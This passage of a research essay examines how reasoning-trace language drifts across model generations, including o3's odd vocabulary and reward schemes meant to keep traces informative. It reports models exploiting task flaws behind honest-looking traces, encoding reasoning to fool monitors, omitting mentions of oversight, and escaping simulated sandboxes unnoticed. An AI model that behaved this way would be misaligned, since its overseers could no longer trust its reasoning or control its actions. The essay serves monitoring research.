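s · d(n) + (1 − s) · b

where b is the base model's own drift when it writes something like a trace. The earlier calculations assumed that b is zero. Suppose instead that the base model is already half as drifted as the previous generation. With s = 0.9, the effective carry-over rate rises to 0.95, and the limit doubles from 10 to 20.

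Contamination on that scale might not require many traces. Even at one web page in ten thousand, they could account for most of the long, exploratory reasoning on the web, which a base model would most likely imitate when asked to reason at length. Deliberately adding traces, as in Olmo 3's midtraining, could also raise b. Microsoft AI's effort to keep model-written text out of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining should keep b close to zero.

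### Rewarding traces for being informative

Some anchors need no human reasoning text at all. DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language and the KL term are examples, though both leave room for odd usages. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried rewarding a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For attempt i at problem x, with trace z_i and output o_i, the score is

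I_i = log π(o_i | z_i, x) − log [ (1/K) · Σ_k π(o_i | z_k, x) ]

The first term is high when the model assigns the output a high probability given that output's own trace. The second is the same calculation with the probability averaged over all K traces in the group, where K was 16 in these experiments. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. A vague trace that would suit any output scores about zero. Training divides the score by the output's length, scales and caps it, and adds it to the reward for the task.

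Anwar and colleagues tested this mainly on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and tasks with a flaw the model could exploit. In one task, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. When the models were trained with the task reward alone, a monitor reading their traces became much less accurate on two of the three main tasks. The models had learned to write traces that looked like honest work and then exploit the flaw in the output. An extra reward for convincing the monitor made this worse. When the informativeness reward was also added, the monitor stayed accurate and the models exploited the flaws less.

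The decline under the task reward alone seems to contradict Xiong and colleagues, who found that ordinary outcome-based training made traces easier to monitor. The exploitable flaws probably explain the difference, since they let the models benefit from a misleading trace. Xiong and colleagues also report that the improvement may be smaller when training allows longer contexts, even if performance is higher, so even tasks without such flaws may not guarantee this improvement.

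A language model also graded the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning they contained. On the coding task, coverage was 0.81 with the task reward alone, 1.67 when the monitor reward was added, and 2.60 when the informativeness reward was added too. Legibility was above 3.9 on every task with every combination of rewards. The experiment shows that the method can restore missing information, but not whether it can correct strange language, because the wording had hardly drifted.

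The method can also reduce accuracy, by an amount that is hard to estimate. When Anwar and colleagues trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, its accuracy was 81.6% with the informativeness reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone. With a prompt that described the scoring method and how to exploit it, the two were almost equal, at 90.0% and 89.8%. The model explicitly tried to game the score in only about 1% of attempts.

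As an anchor for language, the score's main weakness is that the model being trained also does the reading. A trace in a private code scores well as long as the model understands the code. Anwar and colleagues explored this with simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for answering correctly while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. They ran the training five times with the informativeness reward:

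- In one run, the model gave up on fooling the monitor and wrote out its working legibly.
- In three, it partly hid its working, sometimes by including mistakes that it then ignored.
- In the last, the monitor had instructions to accept traces that merely seemed incomplete, so leaving out steps was no longer a reliable way to fool it. The model wrote heavily encoded traces instead. These received by far the highest informativeness score, but the model failed at the task.

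The failure suggests that reasoning in a code is hard for small models, at least, but the score did not discourage it.

Anwar and colleagues suggest having a different model, such as the monitor, calculate the score. A trace would then have to be informative to that model, and a usage that only the model that wrote it could interpret would add nothing to the score. If the scoring model was trained on human-written text, that text would again be part of the standard for judging traces. The scoring model would have a role similar to that of the pictures in the translation game, because it would check that the words still have their meaning.

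The reader would have to stay fixed over several generations, for the same reason that any judge of writing would. But a much older model might fail to follow difficult reasoning even in ordinary English, and its scores would then push a capable model toward simpler arguments as well as plainer words.

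## What successive generations of released models show

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have each released several generations of reasoning models, which outsiders could compare for signs of drift. The comparison is difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of their models' traces, and few developers publish much about how they trained each model. Outsiders can often show that two models share a habit, but they can seldom show how it passed from one to the other.

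### The odd words of o3

OpenAI's o3 has some of the strangest reasoning traces published from a major model. A trace from late in its training contains the fragment "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test".

In a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI compared o3's reasoning traces on GPQA science questions with web text from 2017, when people still wrote nearly all of it. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces. The ratio is so large partly because the word is rare in human writing. A word that people use once in ten million words would appear about once every 170 words at 60,000 times that rate.

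The odd words were more common on GPQA than in tests of scheming, so they are not just a reaction to safety tests. In Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 podcast interview, Schoen said that the mix of words varies by task, with "illusions" everywhere in some and "marinade" in others. He roughly estimates that the words make good sense about a third of the time. He suspects that the model began repeating them for no particular reason and later came to use them meaningfully in some cases.

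According to Schoen, the words started at about the same rates as in the 2017 web text and became far more common during the reinforcement learning that taught o3 to solve problems. So o3 probably did not inherit them from an earlier model's traces. They are new drift (r), and a large amount built up within one generation.

Some ordinary words changed meaning in the same period. In a study that OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 saved before its safety training. Across five test scenarios, early versions rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever might be grading or monitoring the model from outside the scenario. Comparing word frequencies had been enough to find "disclaim" and "illusions", but the researchers found the changed meanings only by extensive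 manual reading.

The model also wrote "Redwood" up to 0.35 times per thousand tokens. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, but the model used the name for many things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. In the five scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

### What safety training added

The best-known o3 traces repeat odd words in long strings, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen reported in a 2026 online exchange that these strings come almost entirely from a later stage, when OpenAI fine-tuned o3's reasoning as part of its safety training. He had not known this when he wrote the 2025 paper. Traces from before that stage have much less repetition, but they already contain the new terms and changed meanings and are still far from plain English. The OpenAI study documents the changed meanings, but the claim about repetition rests on Schoen's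 account.

If he is right, people who cite o3 as an example of drift are often describing two things with different causes. The changes of meaning came with reinforcement learning for right answers, while fine-tuning on traces produced most of the strings. Fine-tuning on traces therefore doesn't always bring a model's language closer to normal.

Nobody has explained why the repetition grew. One possibility is that o3 learned the new style imperfectly, since a student model that has only partly learned how its teacher moves from one thought to the next tends to get stuck repeating itself. Whatever the reason, any successor trained on the finished o3's traces would have been exposed to both kinds of oddity.

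### From o3 to GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max write in a similar way. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, published excerpts from the models' reasoning traces that contain "marinade" and "illusions". METR also noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested but attributed the test to Redwood Research. OpenAI's researchers suspect that GPT-5 was using the name as loosely as o3 did.

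Separate training runs seem to drift in different directions, so these models probably didn't all arrive at "marinade" by chance. They could have learned it from o3's traces. Alternatively, they may share a base model with o3, or have trained on similar tasks that rewarded the same words. o3 started out using the words at normal rates, so a shared base model could not already have had the habit, but it could have made all three models prone to develop it. "Redwood" is weaker evidence than "marinade", because any model trained on Redwood Research's publications might connect the name with AI tests.

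The idea that GPT-5 learned from o3's traces is a reasonable guess. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) says OpenAI is known to sometimes fine-tune models on the outputs of earlier ones, and warns that later models may inherit traces that are hard to monitor. This does not establish which outputs OpenAI used for GPT-5, or whether they included traces.

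OpenAI could settle much of this by counting odd words in the output of GPT-5 from just before reinforcement learning. If "marinade" was already common, GPT-5 inherited the habit, but if the word was rare and spread during reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning produced the same habit a second time.

Later models have kept some of o3's phrasing and added new patterns. "Let's craft", which o3 writes when it is about to draft an answer, has survived through several generations. Schoen says that from GPT-5 onward, OpenAI's models often replace the last word of a sentence with a blank in quotation marks. Nobody has published counts of the same word on the same questions for o3 and its successors, so we can't tell whether the total amount of drift has grown.

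The one measure available for several models is the share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script, which Apollo measured and OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Model | Non-Latin share | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,300 |
| GPT-5.2 (a test version) | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share fell slightly and then rose about 46-fold in one step, which does not fit gradual accumulation. Copying at a carry-over rate near 1 would have kept the share about the same, so something about GPT-5.3-Codex's own training, or the text it learned from, must have been different. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes within English sentences, and that they were more common when the reasoning had broken down into loops. A reader could recover many of their meanings with a dictionary, so the increase is weak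 evidence on whether words are acquiring private meanings.

Some evidence also points to plainer language in later models. Two GPT-5.2 traces that OpenAI published contain none of o3's odd vocabulary, although two traces are too few to show much. Schoen has since described the traces of newer GPT-5 models as sounding much more like a polite assistant. He thinks it more likely that something in training pushed the traces to look acceptable than that drift partly reversed.

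### When graders saw the traces by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, because a model that loses reward for incriminating thoughts may stop writing them down. In 2026 the company discovered that it had accidentally broken this policy. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a new automated check of past training runs found that graders had received reasoning traces during part of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

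OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft to review. OpenAI relied mainly on two results. Giving graders access to the traces made no easily measured difference to the rewards they gave, and a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

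The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. Much of the rest has to do with scale. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose that seeing the trace changed the score in 1% of those cases, which is too few for OpenAI's comparison to detect. If the whole training run had ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the trace would still have influenced the reward on

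1.5% × 1% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

That is more reinforcement learning than in almost any published research on how quickly such pressure damages monitoring. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly concerning.

There is no evidence that the accident changed the models' wording, but it makes readable traces from these models a poor test of what outcome-based reinforcement learning does by itself. The accident could also have affected other models indirectly. If GPT-5.5 learned from GPT-5.4's outputs, it could have learned to leave out the same things. The reviewer thinks this inheritance could matter more than the accident, as could pressure on final answers that also affects the traces.

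### The Claude models

In Jose's comparison, Claude traces were easier to read than those of the open reasoning models. According to the second-hand account, Anthropic stopped rewarding the content of traces with Claude 4.5. If that is right, the readable style persisted without a direct reward, most likely because fine-tuning used older traces.

Schoen doubts that the pressure ever stopped. The technical error that exposed traces to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes affected three models that came after Claude 4.5. He suspects that similar leaks affected other Claude models, and that no Claude model's traces have ever developed without this pressure.

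The writer nostalgebraist, who has examined traces from many model families, is not convinced that the error explains the readability. The graders received the traces with no instructions on how to use them, so it is hard to predict what they would have rewarded. OpenAI's deliberate training on o3's traces had made them less readable, which neither nostalgebraist nor Schoen expected. Schoen replies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work differently, and that rewarding a model for acceptable-looking reasoning is well known to teach concealment. Both points seem fair. The 8% figure is large enough that Claude is not a clean example, but it doesn't show that graders caused the plain English.

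Schoen says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that users complain about both Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol heavily using their own terminology during long tasks. This happens in text users can see and resembles the clipped "Merge is owner-gated" style.

A trace written in plain sentences can still be too long to follow. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, the reasoning for a single attempt by Claude Mythos Preview ran to about 100 million tokens, which would take one person reading 250 words a minute more than two working years to read. The model had become fixated on two real GitHub users who had nothing to do with the test, apparently after getting confused when it condensed its earlier context. An error like that is hard to find in so much text.

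### DeepSeek and the other open models

Anyone can read the traces of models with downloadable weights, and people who have read many of them report no wording as strange as o3's. According to nostalgebraist, traces from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, StepFun, MiMo and Longcat families are much closer to ordinary English than o3's, as are those of the closed Gemini and Grok models. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. So strange wording doesn't seem to increase with ability across companies.

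1a3orn looked through hundreds of traces from Ling, MiniMax, DeepSeek and other models, partly to reproduce Jose's results, and found no unintelligible reasoning that seemed to arise naturally. DeepSeek V3.2's puzzle traces are clipped, but most readers could work them out.

These are impressions from experienced readers, who used no fixed sample or scoring method. A reader looking for gibberish could easily miss a familiar word used in a slightly new sense, which is the kind of change that took so much effort to find in o3. The model families are also not independent, since many developers trained on R1's traces. If R1's style was readable, that alone could explain why several families are readable.

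DeepSeek's history supports both sides. Schoen points out that R1 became readable only after DeepSeek cleaned its starting examples and rewarded it for staying in one language, and that R1-Zero, trained without those steps, was harder to read. nostalgebraist replies that even R1-Zero, which had almost no such protection, is much easier to read than o3. If neglecting legibility normally led to o3's style, other developers should have produced it by accident, and none is known to have done so.

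### The disagreement over what happens by default

Schoen, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn all regard o3's repeated strings as a defect, and none of them thinks that models are inventing a language from nothing. They disagree about what reinforcement learning does to the meanings of words if the developer takes no precautions.

Schoen thinks that meanings change by default because nothing in outcome-based training keeps words close to standard usage. He notes that meanings also drift in people's private notes and in isolated communities. As evidence, he cites o3's "watchers", R1-Zero's traces and the gibberish that Meta's researchers had to filter out. He expects that easy remedies exist but that companies may not apply them carefully. Since he expects some mess, he finds a very tidy trace more worrying than a messy one, because the tidiness suggests that training rewarded the model for sounding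 good.

This position seems hard to test to nostalgebraist, because an unreadable trace counts as support for it and a readable one is taken to mean that the developer intervened. Some of the readable models may have had such training, but for most of them nobody outside the company knows. nostalgebraist thinks current models can perform equally well with readable or unreadable traces, so which kind a model produces depends on the details of its training setup, especially the starting point. On this view, o3 is an outlier whose training took an unusual path.

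1a3orn puts more weight on midtraining and thinks it largely sets the style of a model's traces. A model midtrained on odd traces will probably write odd traces. To save time, OpenAI probably trained the GPT-5 models on o3's traces or used those traces as a warm-up, so the whole series counts as one piece of evidence about strange language. 1a3orn expects OpenAI to drop the style eventually because it makes reasoning worse and costs money.

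At first, 1a3orn also suspected that the published examples were extremely selective, perhaps one trace in a thousand. After another participant cited the measured frequencies of "overshadow" and "Redwood", 1a3orn accepted that the odd words are very common, but was still wary of drawing conclusions from the examples. The same participant asked why OpenAI would not have filtered o3's traces for legibility before reusing them. If nearly every trace contained odd wording, a strict filter would have left almost nothing to train on. 1a3orn guessed that OpenAI filtered lightly and was reluctant to do more.

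In terms of the drift equation, Schoen mainly claims that r is well above zero unless a developer acts. 1a3orn claims that s is high, but that r can be close to zero with good training. If nostalgebraist is right that a clean starting point keeps reinforcement learning on a readable path, a drifted starting point may lead it further off that path, and drift would compound. A lineage that began with readable traces would be fairly safe, while one that began with o3's might get worse until someone reset it.

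The three views lead to different expectations for the next generation:

- Schoen would expect changed meanings to appear again in any model with a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning and no pressure on its traces. If a company's traces suddenly became neat, he would look for a change in what it rewarded.
- nostalgebraist would expect most families to stay about as readable as they are now, with differences that follow each developer's training setup more than the model's ability.
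- 1a3orn would expect "marinade" to go where the old traces go. It should persist in models midtrained on text descended from o3, and disappear once OpenAI cleans or replaces that text.

The best test would take a model with plain-English traces and train it for a long time with reinforcement learning, with no penalties or graders applied to the trace. Schoen's view would have much stronger support if words such as "watchers" took on new senses in several model families, but o3 would look like an accident if meanings stayed the same in most of them. Released models can't provide this test, because no major developer has published a full account of the pressures on its traces. OpenAI's records of o3 come closest, and they support Schoen's view of that model. The readable open models are some evidence against extending the result to other developers' models, though weaker than their number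 suggests.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected. Most of the published figures in their UK AI Security Institute report of December 2, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concern what models can do without writing anything or what they can leave out on request, so those figures are not evidence of drift.

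凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's system card for Astra notes that the model may have seen some questions from an earlier version of this test during training.

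Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

The most alarming figure comes from a test in which the institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched only the models' actions, so odd wording in their reasoning could not have made any difference. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, up from less than 15% for earlier models. It refused 64% of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all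 runs.

Illegible reasoning and unwritten reasoning need different remedies. If a trace contains "watchers" where a person would write "graders", a better reader or a glossary could recover the meaning, but neither can recover reasoning that the model did internally and never wrote down. The two also have different causes. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues link unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, so it could increase even if no model ever learned from an earlier model's traces.

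Omission lies between the two, since the model could write its thoughts down but doesn't. OpenAI found an ambiguous example in o3. In a test that put the model under pressure to falsify a log, the share of attempts that mentioned graders or oversight fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% in the released version. The share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have begun to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write about being graded. OpenAI's researchers were still working on a way to tell which, and this would be just as hard if the remaining 2.7% were in perfect English.

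The newest models show more signs of this kind of problem. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. None of these reports measures how ordinary the models' wording is.

Astra's system card reports a test that bears on hidden meanings. OpenAI gave Astra a mathematics problem to solve secretly alongside its main task, and a monitor with access to the trace and the actions always detected when Astra did so. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This is some reassurance that another model can still recognize a recent model's reasoning when that reasoning has to be written down. However, the monitor was already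 looking for unrelated mathematics, and mathematical notation is harder to disguise than a word such as "watchers".

If models need their traces less, drift could either increase or decrease. The wording of a trace that hardly affects the answer can change without lowering the model's reward, so unwritten reasoning might allow more drift. But unwritten reasoning could also make traces shorter, which would give a successor less odd text to copy. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

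| Family | What people have observed | What is known about training on earlier models' output | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 to GPT-5.3-Codex | Measured odd vocabulary and changed meanings in o3; some of the same words in GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max; a jump in non-Latin text in GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes on earlier outputs; use of o3's traces for GPT-5 is a guess | Possible shared base; similar training tasks; few published traces |
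| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra | Plainer traces in newer GPT-5 models, by Schoen's account; more unwritten reasoning and more control in Astra | As above | Accidental grading up to GPT-5.4; changes in ability and architecture |
| Claude | Readable traces; private terminology in long tasks | Fine-tuning on older traces, by a second-hand account | Reported direct rewards before Claude 4.5; accidental exposure in 8% of episodes for three later models |
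| DeepSeek | Mixed languages in R1-Zero; mostly readable traces in R1; clipped wording in V3.2 | Documented in detail for R1 | Cleaned examples; language reward; length penalty; faulty hosting in one study |
| Other open models | Close to ordinary English, according to people who have read many traces | Many learned from R1's traces | Informal reading; undisclosed pressure on traces; families not independent |
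| Gemini and Grok | Closer to ordinary English than o3; lower monitorability in Gemini 4 Argon | Not public | Undisclosed pressure on traces; monitorability is not a measure of wording |
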